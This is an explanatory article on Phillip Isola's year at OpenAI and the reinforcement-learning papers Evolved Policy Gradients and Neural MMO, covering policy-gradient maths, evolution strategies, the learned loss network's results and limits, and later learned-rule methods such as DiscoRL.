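# Phillip Isola at OpenAI: Evolved Policy Gradients and Neural MMO

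## What did Phillip Isola work on at OpenAI?

Phillip Isola is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he studies computer vision and machine learning. In 2017 and 2018 he spent a year as a visiting research scientist at OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, which later made ChatGPT. He is a named author on two projects from that period, both in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Evolved Policy Gradients (EPG) is a method for learning the formula that such a program uses to correct itself. Researchers usually write this formula by hand. Neural MMO is a simulated world, modelled on online role-playing games, in which many programs learn at once while they compete for food and water.

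### The road to OpenAI

Isola came to reinforcement learning from the study of vision. On his personal website he lists a computer science degree from Yale, where he started research with the psychologist Brian Scholl, and a PhD in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT under the vision scientist Ted Adelson. His thesis was about perceptual grouping, which is how people and machines combine parts of an image into one object. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in Alexei Efros's group at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked on image-to-image translation, which uses networks to turn a sketch into a photographic image or a black-and-white photo into a colour one.

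MIT then offered him a faculty post, which he accepted but deferred for a year to go to OpenAI. Seven years later, he briefly explained his reasons to Adam Zewe of MIT News in the profile *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*, which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences carried on 11 November 2025. He recalled that OpenAI was a nonprofit and said, "I liked the idealistic mission at that time." He also recalled that its researchers were very good at reinforcement learning, which he thought was important to learn more about. He enjoyed the scientific freedom there, but after a year he was ready to return to MIT and start his own research group.

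### The record of the two projects

*Evolved Policy Gradients* has seven authors, listed in this order: Rein Houthooft (the corresponding author), Richard Chen, Isola, Bradly Stadie, Filip Wolski, Jonathan Ho and Pieter Abbeel. They posted the paper in February 2018. OpenAI announced the method on its blog on 18 April, calling it "experimental", and the paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that December. In the conference version, Isola is the only author with three affiliations: OpenAI, Berkeley and MIT.

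Joseph Suarez, then a Stanford student, had started working on the problem behind Neural MMO independently. In 2018 he took a semester off for a six-month internship at OpenAI, where, according to his website, he "formalized and released the first public version". The paper, *Neural MMO*, by Suarez, Yilun Du, Isola and Igor Mordatch, came out on 2 March 2019, and OpenAI announced the release two days later. Isola had left by then, but the project still counts as OpenAI work. In a footnote to a later paper, *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020), Suarez, Du and colleagues place the first version at OpenAI and its successor at MIT.

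Suarez names himself as the author of the environment's code in the README of OpenAI's *Neural MMO* code repository. He credits Du with helping to run experiments, particularly setting up tournaments, and calls Isola and Mordatch "invaluable collaborators and advisers throughout the project". Suarez later wrote his MIT doctoral thesis on Neural MMO with Isola as his advisor.

In January 2018, Zhang, Isola and colleagues also published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, which lists Isola under both Berkeley and OpenAI. They showed that the internal features of image-recognition networks match human judgements of visual similarity far better than earlier measures did. In an April 2022 post on X, Isola recalled that a few people at OpenAI had written a short story, "The Bees", in 2018 with a GPT language model as "co-author".

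### His later views on AI

None of Isola's readily found public remarks on the risks of AI dates from his year at OpenAI. An early one comes from a May 2019 MIT News interview about generative adversarial networks, the technique behind his image-translation work. In this technique, one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Isola said he was "definitely concerned" that people would use such networks to make and spread misleading content. He was also optimistic about technical remedies, such as software that detects traces of manipulation and cryptographic signatures that verify a photo as unedited.

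By 2025 Isola was discussing broader questions about AI. Zewe reports that he believes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can learn and apply knowledge as well as people can, is not that far off. He expects smart machines to exist alongside "humans who still have a lot of agency and control", rather than a life of leisure, and said he had no answers yet about how he could help in such a world. According to Zewe, Isola thinks that a better scientific understanding of the intelligence in AI systems will help society integrate them safely and effectively. On his website, he likewise says his group aims to understand intelligence in order to prevent its harms and reap its benefits. He doesn't explain in either place how this understanding would prevent any particular harm. The 2018 and 2019 papers, which he wrote with other people, are about how agents learn and shouldn't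 be read as expressing these views.

### Reinforcement learning with a simulated ant

Both projects assume the same basic ideas, and one example can illustrate most of them. The example is a simulated ant with four legs and a motor at each joint, placed in an arena with a target. Houthooft and colleagues used an ant like this in some of their experiments.

The *agent* is the program that controls the ant. At each short time step t, the agent observes the state, s_t, which might include the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the target. It chooses an action, a_t, which sets how hard each motor pushes. It then gets a *reward*, r_t, a single number the researchers defined in advance, such as how much closer the ant has just moved to the target.

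The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a discount factor (explained below) and a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. For the ant, T is the simulator's physics. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history.

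The agent's *policy*, written π, is its rule for turning observations into actions. The rule is a neural network, and θ stands for all of its adjustable weights. In the training described here, the network produces probabilities, and π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. For motors with continuous settings, π(a|s) is instead a probability density. The network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the agent draws an action at random from that curve. The randomness is useful because an ant that always did the same thing in the same situation would never discover that something else works better.

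A high reward at one step can be a bad sign. The ant may lunge forward, gain ground, and land on its back. What matters is the *return* R, the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, with later rewards counted for less:

R = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + … + γ^H·r_H

H is the last step of the episode, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suarez and colleagues set it to 0.99 in Neural MMO. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. Discounting therefore also affects how far ahead an agent benefits from planning. The aim of training is to find the weights θ that maximize the *expected* return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the starting state, the physics and the agent's own choices.

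### From return to loss

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The researcher writes a *loss function*, whose value should be low when the network does well. The computer calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

This procedure is difficult to apply to the ant because the return depends on the weights only through the simulator, with its collisions and slipping feet, and the agent has no formula for the simulator that it could differentiate. *Policy gradient* methods avoid this problem with some algebra. The probability of a whole episode is the probability of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the transition rule's probability for each next state. The expected return is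 the sum, over all possible episodes, of this probability times the episode's return R. The gradient of a probability p with respect to θ equals p times the gradient of log p, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum of separate terms. The terms for the starting state and the physics do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero, which leaves only the policy's terms. The gradient of the expected return is therefore the average, over episodes, of R times the gradient of Σ log π(a|s), and the agent can estimate it by letting the ant run and recording what happens.

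Written as a loss to be lowered, this becomes

L = −E[R · Σ log π(a|s)]

E is the average over episodes the agent has played with its current policy. R is the return of an episode. Σ sums over the steps of that episode, and log π(a|s) is the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the action the ant took. The minus sign is there because gradient descent minimizes a quantity, while the goal is to increase return. *Evolved Policy Gradients* writes the formula without the minus sign, for use with gradient ascent, which gives the same policy update.

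Suppose, as a simplification, that the ant chooses among a few discrete moves, and that at some point it turned left when its policy gave that move a probability of 0.1. If the episode ended with a return of 10, this step contributes −10 · log 0.1, or about 23, to the loss. Raising the probability of turning left to 0.2 would lower the contribution to about 16. If the return had been 2, the same change would have lowered it only from 4.6 to 3.2. Training thus pushes up the probability of every action the ant took, and pushes harder after good episodes. Since the probabilities must add up to one, actions that tend to come before high returns become more likely and the others less likely.

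The method is crude because it reinforces every action in a good episode, including the bad ones, and only averaging over many episodes separates them. A common improvement is to replace the raw return with the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action turned out than the agent expected from that state. Training then directly lowers the probability of actions that did worse than expected. The first Neural MMO agents learned by a plain policy gradient with a correction of this kind, using a value function to predict the return from each state.

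The loss in this formula is also a stand-in, or "surrogate". A lower value does not show that the ant walks better. The loss is useful because its gradient, computed at the current policy, gives a good direction for changing the weights. Another loss with a more helpful gradient would work better, and EPG searches for one.

Step size is another weakness. The episodes show what happens under the current policy, so they are a poor guide to a very different one, and a single large update can ruin the policy of an ant that had learned to walk. *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, limits how far each update can move the policy's action probabilities. In its usual form, the loss offers no further gain once an action's probability has shifted by more than a set fraction, often 20%. Houthooft and colleagues note that the same hand-designed loss has worked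 for problems from Atari games to robot control, and they used PPO as the main baseline for EPG.

### Other learners, other tasks

If a second ant with its own network joins the arena, and only the first to reach the target collects the reward, the second ant's behaviour becomes part of the first ant's environment, and so part of the transition rule T. But the second ant is learning too. A route that used to win can start to lose because the rival has become faster, even though the physics and the target haven't changed. Researchers call such a task *nonstationary*. The policy gradient still gives the right direction against the rival's current behaviour, but the agent has no fixed problem to converge on, and its old experience becomes outdated. Competition may also help, because each ant's progress gives the other a harder problem without anyone having to design one. Suarez and colleagues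 open their paper with a larger example of this idea, noting that people often attribute the emergence of complex life to an arms race among organisms competing for finite resources.

A task can also change because the researchers swap it for another. If they train an ant to reach a target in one corner, then move the target and start a new ant with random weights, an ordinary policy gradient method has to start over, and the new ant fails as often as the first one did. *Metalearning* is an attempt to avoid this repetition by generalising from some tasks to others, rather than from some data points to others as ordinary learning tries to do. The researcher defines a family of tasks, here one for each position of the target, and trains on many tasks drawn from it to find something that makes the next one faster to learn.

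Methods differ in what they carry over to a new task. MAML (2017) carries over a set of starting weights from which a few policy gradient steps should be enough. RL² (2016) carries over a complete policy with a memory, which adapts to the new task without further changes to its weights. In EPG, the new ant starts with random weights and inherits the loss function.

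## How does Evolved Policy Gradients learn a loss function?

Houthooft and colleagues learned a loss, rather than a policy, because they expected losses to transfer better between very different tasks. They pointed to PPO's hand-written loss. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had applied it to simulated robots and 49 Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, with different settings but the same core formula. A trained policy can't be reused as widely, since a network that outputs torques for a robot's leg can't play an Atari game. OpenAI compared the aim of EPG to the way a beginner on the violin can hear whether a sound is an improvement because of earlier experience with other skills.

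The argument is suggestive but incomplete. PPO's loss is general partly because the algebra behind policy gradients holds for any Markov decision process. A loss fitted to one family of simulated robots has no such mathematical basis, so only experiments can show how far it transfers.

Houthooft and colleagues' second reason was that an ordinary policy gradient update is meant to raise the current policy's return, which can leave an agent stuck with a mediocre policy. If the researchers instead score a loss by the agent's performance at the end of training, a loss that makes the agent spend its early episodes exploring can score higher than one that doesn't.

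### The two objectives

EPG has an inner loop, which trains an agent, and an outer loop, which improves the loss that the inner loop uses. The loss is a neural network, L_φ, and φ stands for its weights, just as θ stands for the policy's. M is one task, drawn at random from a family of tasks p(M), and τ is an episode of experience. The inner loop's objective is

θ* = arg min_θ E[L_φ(π_θ, τ)]

In words, it looks for the policy weights that make the learned loss as low as possible on the sampled task. The outer loop's objective is

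φ* = arg max_φ E_M E_τ[R_τ], where the trained policy π_θ* produces the episodes τ

The outer objective is to find the loss weights that give the trained policy the highest return, averaged over the family of tasks. In practice, the inner loop runs for a fixed number of steps, so θ* is the agent's weights after the last step. The outer objective doesn't include the value of L_φ, so a loss that falls very low while the robot lies on its back is still a bad loss.

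Gradient descent can adjust the policy's parameters, θ, because the policy's output is one of the inputs to the loss network. The computer can therefore calculate how a small change in θ would alter that output and, in turn, the loss. The calculation treats the recorded states and actions as fixed numbers, so it needs no formula for the simulator.

The loss weights φ affect the final return only through a long series of policy updates, each of which changes what the robot does next and so what data it collects from the simulator. *Evolved Policy Gradients* states that the final return is not an explicit function of φ, and that evaluating one setting of φ requires training a complete agent.

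Researchers have since found ways to get a gradient for φ, though these have drawbacks. In *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019) trained a critic, a network that estimates the return from a state and an action. Because the critic is differentiable, they could calculate how a change in φ would alter one policy update and, through it, the estimated return. In *DiscoRL*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) also used gradients to learn a network that defines the loss. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), most methods for long training runs calculate the gradient over only one or a few updates. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that this shortcut biases the result, and they still used evolution for most of the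 algorithms they learned.

### Evolution strategies

EPG's outer loop uses *evolution strategies* (ES), which needs only a score for each set of parameters it tries. Salimans, Ho and colleagues had used ES at OpenAI to train policies directly in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and Jonathan Ho also worked on EPG. Each trial in EPG involves training an agent from scratch, rather than playing an episode as in the earlier work.

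Let the score F(φ) be the average return of agents trained with L_φ. ES tries to maximize the average of F over random points φ + σε near φ, where ε is a vector of random noise with one number per parameter, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the changes. This average varies smoothly with φ even where F jumps, as *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) explains, so it has a gradient even if F does not.

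The logarithm trick behind policy gradients gives that gradient. For a bell curve centred on φ, the gradient of the log-probability density at the point φ + σε is ε/σ, and so

∇_φ E[F(φ + σε)] = (1/σ) · E[F(φ + σε) · ε]

ES multiplies each random change to φ by the resulting score, averages the results, and moves φ in that direction. Policy gradients do something similar but randomize actions instead of parameters. Salimans and colleagues show that randomizing parameters helps with long tasks because the noise in a policy gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of time steps, while the corresponding term for ES doesn't grow. This is useful for EPG because its inner loop lasts thousands of steps.

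An example with a single parameter shows the arithmetic. Suppose φ = 1.0 and σ = 0.1, and the noise values are +1 and −1. The outer loop then tests φ = 1.1 and φ = 0.9. Agents trained with the first loss reach an average return of 12, and agents trained with the second reach 8. The estimated gradient is

(12 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / (2 × 0.1) = (12 − 8) / 0.2 = 20

With a step size of 0.01, φ moves by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, to 1.2. This is beyond both tested values, so the update relies on the trend continuing. A real loss network has many weights, and each noise vector changes all of them at once. A good score could be due to any of these changes, so an estimate from only a few vectors would be very rough.

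The example uses the matched values +1 and −1 for simplicity. Salimans and colleagues tested noise in such pairs to make the estimate vary less, but the published EPG algorithm draws each vector at random.

EPG's code also replaces the raw returns with ranks. It sorts the altered losses from worst to best and uses their positions in the update. If the return of 12 in the example had been 1,200, the order would be the same, and so would the update. Salimans and colleagues used ranks to stop a few extreme results from dominating, and found that ranks also made ES less likely to settle early on a poor solution. The code then passes the estimate through Adam, a standard method for adjusting step sizes, before changing φ.

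### One round of the outer loop

One of the test environments, RandomHopper, has a simulated robot with a single leg that earns reward for moving forward. Each task in the family has its own gravity, friction, body mass and limb thickness. One round of the outer loop, which *Evolved Policy Gradients* calls an epoch, goes like this:

1. The outer loop draws 64 noise vectors and adds each one, multiplied by σ, to the current φ. This gives 64 slightly different losses.
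2. It hands the losses to 256 workers, which are copies of the inner loop running in parallel, so four workers test each loss. Every worker samples its own hopper and creates a policy with random weights.
3. The policy controls the hopper for 64 steps. The worker stores the state, action and reward at each step, with a flag that marks the end of an episode. When an episode ends, the simulator puts the hopper back in a starting position.
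4. The worker calculates its version of the loss for those 64 steps, shuffles them into two batches of 32, and takes one gradient descent step on each batch. Together these make one policy update.
5. The worker repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has made 128 policy updates, which takes 128 × 64 = 8,192 steps of experience. (The paper prints 8,196, evidently a slip.)
6. It runs the finished policy for three more episodes and sends their average return to the outer loop.
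7. The outer loop averages the four returns for each loss, ranks the 64 losses, and updates φ once.

The next epoch starts with new noise, new hoppers and new random policies. Only φ carries over. Houthooft and colleagues ran 5,000 epochs.

Some hoppers are easier than others, so a mediocre loss tested on a light robot in weak gravity could beat a better one tested on a heavy robot. Giving each loss to four workers, each with its own hopper, partly cancels out this luck, and the remaining errors should average out over many epochs.

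At test time, the researchers stop the outer loop and freeze φ. They sample a new hopper, give it a policy with random weights, and run the inner loop once. The agent still has to learn by gradient descent over thousands of steps of practice, because EPG gives it a better loss function but not a trained policy.

### Inside the loss network

A standard policy gradient loss uses a fixed formula to combine the return with the log-probability of each action. EPG's loss network can combine its inputs in any way its weights allow, and it can use a long stretch of the agent's recent history. Houthooft and colleagues hoped this would let the loss encourage exploration. They also thought it might adapt the size of the policy updates to the properties of a particular robot, such as its mass.

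A buffer stores the history of the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps. For each step, the network receives the state, the action, the end-of-episode flag and the current policy's probabilities for actions in that state. *Temporal convolutions* condense this record. A convolution applies the same small set of weights to one short window of time after another, so it can detect a pattern, such as a stumble, wherever it occurs in the buffer. The first layer uses eight-step windows that start seven steps apart, which turns 512 steps into about 73 short summaries. The second layer combines these in groups of four. A third layer condenses the result into 32 numbers, called the *context vector*.

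The last part of the network consists of dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. They take one recent step and the context vector as input and output the loss for that step. This part has only one hidden layer, with 16 units, so most of the loss network's structure processes the history.

The buffer covers only a fraction of the hopper's 8,192 steps, so Evolved Policy Gradients adds a *memory unit* that can keep information for longer. It is a layer of 32 units whose input is always the same vector of ones, so its output depends only on its weights. The convolutions and the dense layers both take this output as an additional input. The inner loop adjusts the memory's weights by gradient descent on the loss, so the loss function can store information in them through its gradients and use it in later updates.

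ES evolves φ, the weights of the convolutional and dense layers, and φ stays fixed while an agent trains. Gradient descent trains the policy and the memory unit during each agent's lifetime.

Houthooft and colleagues checked whether the history mattered by measuring how much small changes in the inputs at different steps affected the loss for one step. The loss depended most on the step being scored, but also on the rest of the buffer, including later steps. This is reassuring because it often becomes clear only later whether an action was good.

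### Starting from PPO

A randomly initialised loss network is a poor teacher. If none of the 64 altered losses trains a hopper to do anything useful, their returns differ mostly by chance, and ES has little to work with. The inner loop therefore begins with a mixture of the learned loss and PPO's:

L_total = (1 − α) · L_φ + α · L_PPO

The weight α falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 500 epochs. At the start, the agent trains only on the PPO loss, so φ has no effect. By epoch 250 the two losses have equal weight, and the outer loop can select changes to φ that help an agent already learning to hop through PPO. From epoch 500 on, the agent trains only on the learned loss, both for the remaining nine-tenths of the run and at test time.

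EPG thus depends on a hand-designed algorithm to get started, though the finished loss contains no PPO term. The outer objective scores L_φ only by the returns of the trained agents, not by its resemblance to L_PPO, so the evolved loss is not simply a copy of PPO's.

### What "no reward at test time" means

In several experiments, Houthooft and colleagues compared PPO agents, which received rewards as usual, with EPG agents that received none. On some tasks, the finished loss can train a new agent without a reward signal. Evolving the loss still required rewards throughout, because the outer loop scored every candidate loss by its agents' returns. The PPO term also used rewards in the first 500 epochs.

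It can do so when the agent's observations reveal what the task is, as they clearly do for the hopper. In the standard version of this robot, which Gymnasium's *Hopper* page documents, the policy receives eleven numbers, including the torso's forward speed. The reward is that speed, plus 1 for each step the robot stays upright, minus a small penalty for large motor commands. The loss network's inputs therefore include nearly everything that determines the reward. Over thousands of epochs, evolution can encode the link between forward speed and success in φ.

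DirectionalHopper is different. There the environment rewards either forward or backward hopping, and the robot's observations are the same in both cases. No loss could tell from them which way the robot should go, so the researchers fed the rewards to the loss network as an additional input. The appendix to the longer preprint of *Evolved Policy Gradients* gives the arrangement for each environment:

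| Environment | What varies between tasks | Does the finished loss receive rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| RandomHopper, RandomWalker | Gravity, friction, body mass, limb thickness | No |
| RandomReacher (a jointed arm) | Lengths of the arm's segments | No, but the target's location is an input |
| Fetch (a robot arm) | Target location | No, but the target's location is an input |
| DirectionalHopper, DirectionalHalfCheetah | Whether forward or backward movement earns reward | Yes |
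| GoalAnt | Target location and the ant's starting rotation | Yes |

The preprint is inconsistent about what the loss function receives in GoalAnt. According to the main text, it receives the goal's location, but according to the appendix, the goal is hidden and the loss receives the ant's speed towards it as a reward. The appendix is probably right, because the conference version omits the main text's statement and labels only Fetch "no reward" where it shows the two tasks together.

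Houthooft and colleagues suggest that reward-free training could be useful for a robot that has to learn in the real world, where rewards may be hard to measure, using a loss evolved in simulation, where they are easy to calculate. But the loss would still train the robot for its original goal. If the owner of a RandomHopper robot wanted it to stand still, the evolved loss would keep training it to move forward, and the owner couldn't signal the change because the loss takes no reward as input.

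## How well did the learned loss work, and how far did it generalise?

Houthooft and colleagues compared EPG with PPO on all seven families of simulated robots in the table above. Each curve in their plots averages 20 test runs. EPG agents learned faster than PPO agents and reached higher returns on every family, including the four where only the PPO agents received rewards.

The comparison favoured EPG, though. The preprint describes PPO as only "moderately tuned" and says that such methods struggle when each update uses few samples. Agents here updated their policies every 32 to 128 steps, whereas Schulman and colleagues collected 2,048 steps per update in their robot experiments with PPO. The runs were also short, at 8,192 to 65,536 steps, exactly the length for which evolution had tuned the loss. The curves therefore show early progress, and PPO might have caught up later.

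The evolved loss produced gradients that only partly matched PPO's, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. It usually changed the policy less per update than a random loss network did, but it occasionally caused sudden jumps. In DirectionalHalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot is rewarded for running either forward or backward, the agent first picked up speed in one direction. If that direction was wrong, a burst of large updates turned it round.

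The clearest sign of exploration came from DirectionalHopper, where most PPO agents stagnated. EPG agents tried hopping both ways before settling on the rewarded direction, and their reward curves dip sharply where they tried the wrong one. These dips didn't count against the learned loss, because the outer loop scores only the trained policy.

### GoalAnt and the rival metalearners

MAML finds its starting weights by differentiating through the gradient steps that agents take from them, as *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) explains. The outer loop uses the resulting gradient to change the weights so that the same few steps achieve more.

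*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent network as the policy and gave it rewards and end-of-episode flags along with its observations. The network carries information forward in time in an internal state, which it keeps from one episode to the next as its memory of the task.

RL² performed best on familiar tasks. In DirectionalHalfCheetah it found the right direction almost instantly, because it already had a policy that could run both ways and only had to identify the task. EPG and MAML reached similarly high returns after about 8,000 steps of practice.

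Houthooft and colleagues used GoalAnt to test performance on an unfamiliar task. During metalearning, the four-legged ant's targets were always to its right. On new targets to the right, RL² again succeeded extremely fast. MAML did about as well after a single gradient update using 8,000 steps of experience, and EPG matched RL²'s final performance after training a random policy for 8,192 steps.

Then the researchers put the targets on the left. The RL² agent still walked right, though more slowly, which suggests that it detected the unexpected rewards but couldn't adapt to them. MAML's agent also walked the wrong way after one gradient step. After ten gradient steps (80,000 steps of experience), it had made some progress, because MAML adapts by an ordinary policy gradient, which can train an ant to walk in any direction. EPG's loss trained new ants to reach the left-hand targets quickly.

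This result supports the idea that a loss can transfer where a policy doesn't, but the transfer is modest, and Houthooft and colleagues call it "rudimentary". The robot, the physics and the kind of goal stayed the same. The loss also received a reward signal, the ant's speed towards the target, so it could learn a rule such as "reinforce whatever earned reward", which works equally well for targets on both sides. GoalAnt is therefore no evidence that reward-free training generalises. The preprint contradicts itself on whether the loss also received the target's location, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the loss did receive the location, it also worked for target positions outside the range it had evolved on.

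### Where the loss broke down

Two further tests in the preprint went less well. In the first, the researchers took a loss that had evolved to train hoppers for 128 policy updates and ran it for 1,536. Returns declined after the first 128 updates and eventually collapsed. Evolution had tested the loss only on agents within their first 128 updates, so it had not selected against losses that did harm later. The researchers fixed this by starting each agent in the inner loop from a policy picked at random from those trained in earlier epochs. With a loss evolved this way, agents kept learning well past 128 updates.

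In the second test, they changed the policy network. The RandomWalker loss had evolved with policies that had two hidden layers of 64 units. With a different number of layers or units, or a different activation function, agents still learned to walk to some extent, but less well than with the original network. PPO's loss isn't tied to a particular network in this way.

EPG did better in an experiment without resets, where the simulator no longer returned the ant to its starting position after each episode. PPO agents tended to get stuck in positions they couldn't escape, and their returns stayed near zero. EPG agents learned to reach the target several times in one lifetime. However, the researchers had evolved the loss for exactly this condition.

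### The cost of evolving a loss

According to the preprint, each worker took about 196 million simulator steps to evolve the loss for RandomReacher, the jointed arm. With 256 workers, the total was about 50 billion steps. One test run with the finished loss takes 65,536 steps, so evolving the loss used as much experience as roughly 766,000 test runs. The 196 million steps per worker imply about 3,000 epochs, but the paper elsewhere gives 5,000, which would bring the total to about 84 billion steps.

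So much training would be worthwhile only if a great many agents used the same loss. It also made EPG hard for others to test. Kirsch and colleagues evolved EPG losses on pairs of different robots, allowing a billion steps for each, and the losses performed very poorly. One evolved on a running robot and a hopper trained new hoppers to an average return of 20, against 1,894 for PPO. But a billion steps is only about a fiftieth of the RandomReacher budget, and evolving a loss for two different robots is harder than evolving one for variants of the same robot. The retest shows that EPG needs an enormous amount of experience, but not how well it would work with enough.

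### The reviewers' objections

NIPS (2018), now called NeurIPS, published four reviews with the paper. The reviewers liked the idea but raised several objections that the experiments only partly address.

Two of them asked for ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to find out which ones matter. One wanted to know whether EPG would fail without its initial help from PPO, and another asked what the memory unit contributed. The paper has no such experiments. In the preprint, evolution gave stable results across five random seeds on several families, but this doesn't show whether a much simpler loss would have worked as well.

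A reviewer also objected that the comparison with PPO left out the time spent training the loss, and asked how PPO would do with the same amount of computation. The preprint states how much computation was used for RandomReacher, but Houthooft and colleagues never ran PPO with an equal amount. In their closest experiment, both methods had an outer loop that evolved the policy's starting weights. PPO agents then improved quickly and levelled off, while EPG agents often began lower and finished higher, so metalearning the starting weights alone wasn't enough for PPO to match EPG.

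The third complaint was that the tasks were too simple to suggest that the method would work on real robots. Houthooft and colleagues didn't try EPG on a physical robot, and they present their results as a proof of concept.

The same reviewer questioned whether the evolved network was really a loss. It might be a stored model of the reward, which would explain why agents could learn without receiving any. This is quite plausible for RandomHopper, but it can't be the full explanation for DirectionalHopper or GoalAnt, where the loss has to use rewards as they arrive. Another reviewer suggested replacing the network with a sum of learned rewards for individual steps and measuring how much performance drops, which would be a good test, but the paper doesn't include it.

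### From one robot to many games

Houthooft and colleagues acknowledged that a loss EPG evolved for the ant would probably be useless for the Atari game Space Invaders. They thought there might be "a long road ahead" before learned methods beat standard ones and are equally general.

Later researchers made progress partly by changing the inputs to the learned loss. EPG's loss network takes the robot's raw observations, which is why it can sometimes work without rewards. But this also limits it to one body, because a network built for a hopper's eleven numbers can't accept the pixels of a game. In MetaGenRL, by Kirsch and colleagues, the loss instead receives rewards, actions and estimates of future return. After metalearning on a running robot and a lunar lander, it trained hoppers to an average return of 2,363, ahead of PPO's 1,894. Kirsch and colleagues cite EPG and describe their loss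 as similar to it. They say their method is more efficient largely because it uses gradients, which let them metalearn from 12 million steps.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) went further with a rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). The paper also cites EPG, which it classes as "domain-specific". LPG's inputs are rewards, the probability of the chosen action, and 30 numbers that the agent outputs for each state. The researchers didn't assign these numbers a meaning, but during metalearning the numbers came to encode predictions of future reward, much like hand-designed value functions.

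The outer loop of LPG uses *meta-gradients*. It differentiates through a series of the agent's updates to calculate how each weight of the rule affected the result, whereas ES gives a whole training run a single score. LPG learned its rule on small grid worlds and other toy problems. The rule then trained agents that beat human scores on 14 Atari games, but overall it performed worse than A2C, a standard hand-designed policy gradient method.

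In *DiscoRL*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on LPG, applied the same approach on a far larger scale. They learned one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, on those games plus two other collections. The rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks. They also performed well in games that were not used in the metalearning and had very different observations and actions.

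| Method | How the outer loop improves the rule | What the rule receives | Furthest transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPG (2018) | Evolution strategies | Observations, actions, policy outputs; sometimes rewards | Same ant, targets on the other side |
| MetaGenRL (2019) | Gradients through a critic | Actions, rewards, value estimates | A different robot |
| LPG (2020) | Meta-gradients | Rewards, action probabilities, the agent's predictions | From toy problems to Atari |
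| DiscoRL (2025) | Meta-gradients | Actions, rewards, the agent's predictions | New games such as NetHack and Sokoban |

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, puts the total experience used for the best Disco57 rule at roughly 34 billion steps, fewer than EPG used for a single jointed arm. DiscoRL did not have the same advantage in computing, because its agents were large networks that learned from images. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's AI chip cores.

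Evolution remains useful despite the development of meta-gradients. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of learning parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm, including evolved neural networks and program code proposed by a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. For a component of PPO's loss with few inputs, the language model's proposals did worse than the evolved network on the training tasks but better on new ones. The language model also needed far fewer trials, and people could read its code. For an optimiser with about 20 inputs, most of its proposals failed and the evolved network did better. The language model needed a working algorithm to start from, much as EPG needed PPO. Far stronger language models have appeared since, and they may be able to handle many inputs. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) combines language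 models with evolution to search over executable training programs, each built around a differentiable loss.

### How general is DiscoRL's rule?

By 2025, seven years after the forecast, a learned rule could outperform standard methods on major benchmarks. Independent tests from late 2026 suggest that it isn't yet as general as those methods.

Gaspard tried Disco103 on six tasks, using small networks that read a game's memory instead of its screen, and compared it with DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015 that learns to predict the future reward of each action. On Space Invaders, the example game in "Evolved Policy Gradients", Disco103 agents averaged 220 points and DQN agents 297. Disco103 did better than DQN on two other Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, and worse on Breakout and two simple control tasks. These agents were much smaller than the ones DiscoRL was designed around and trained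 for far less time, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the rule can perform at its best. But they do show that it doesn't reliably replace older methods in every setting.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, ran the kind of ablation on Disco103 that the reviewers had wanted for EPG. Like EPG's loss, Disco103 has a memory that lasts through an agent's training. In Catch, a simple game about catching a falling ball, Disco103 worked well when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo reset the memory after every update, Disco103 no longer worked well with rewards smaller than normal.

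Luo's other results are less favourable to Disco103. When the controls in Catch switched direction, Disco103 agents seemed to recover better than DQN agents, but the advantage disappeared once both methods stored the same amount of past experience. In DeepSea, a test of whether agents can find a well-hidden reward, Disco103 solved 12 of 15 runs at the greatest depth any method mastered. A2C and DQN each solved 11, so a learned rule evidently doesn't guarantee better exploration than older methods, although PPO did clearly worse.

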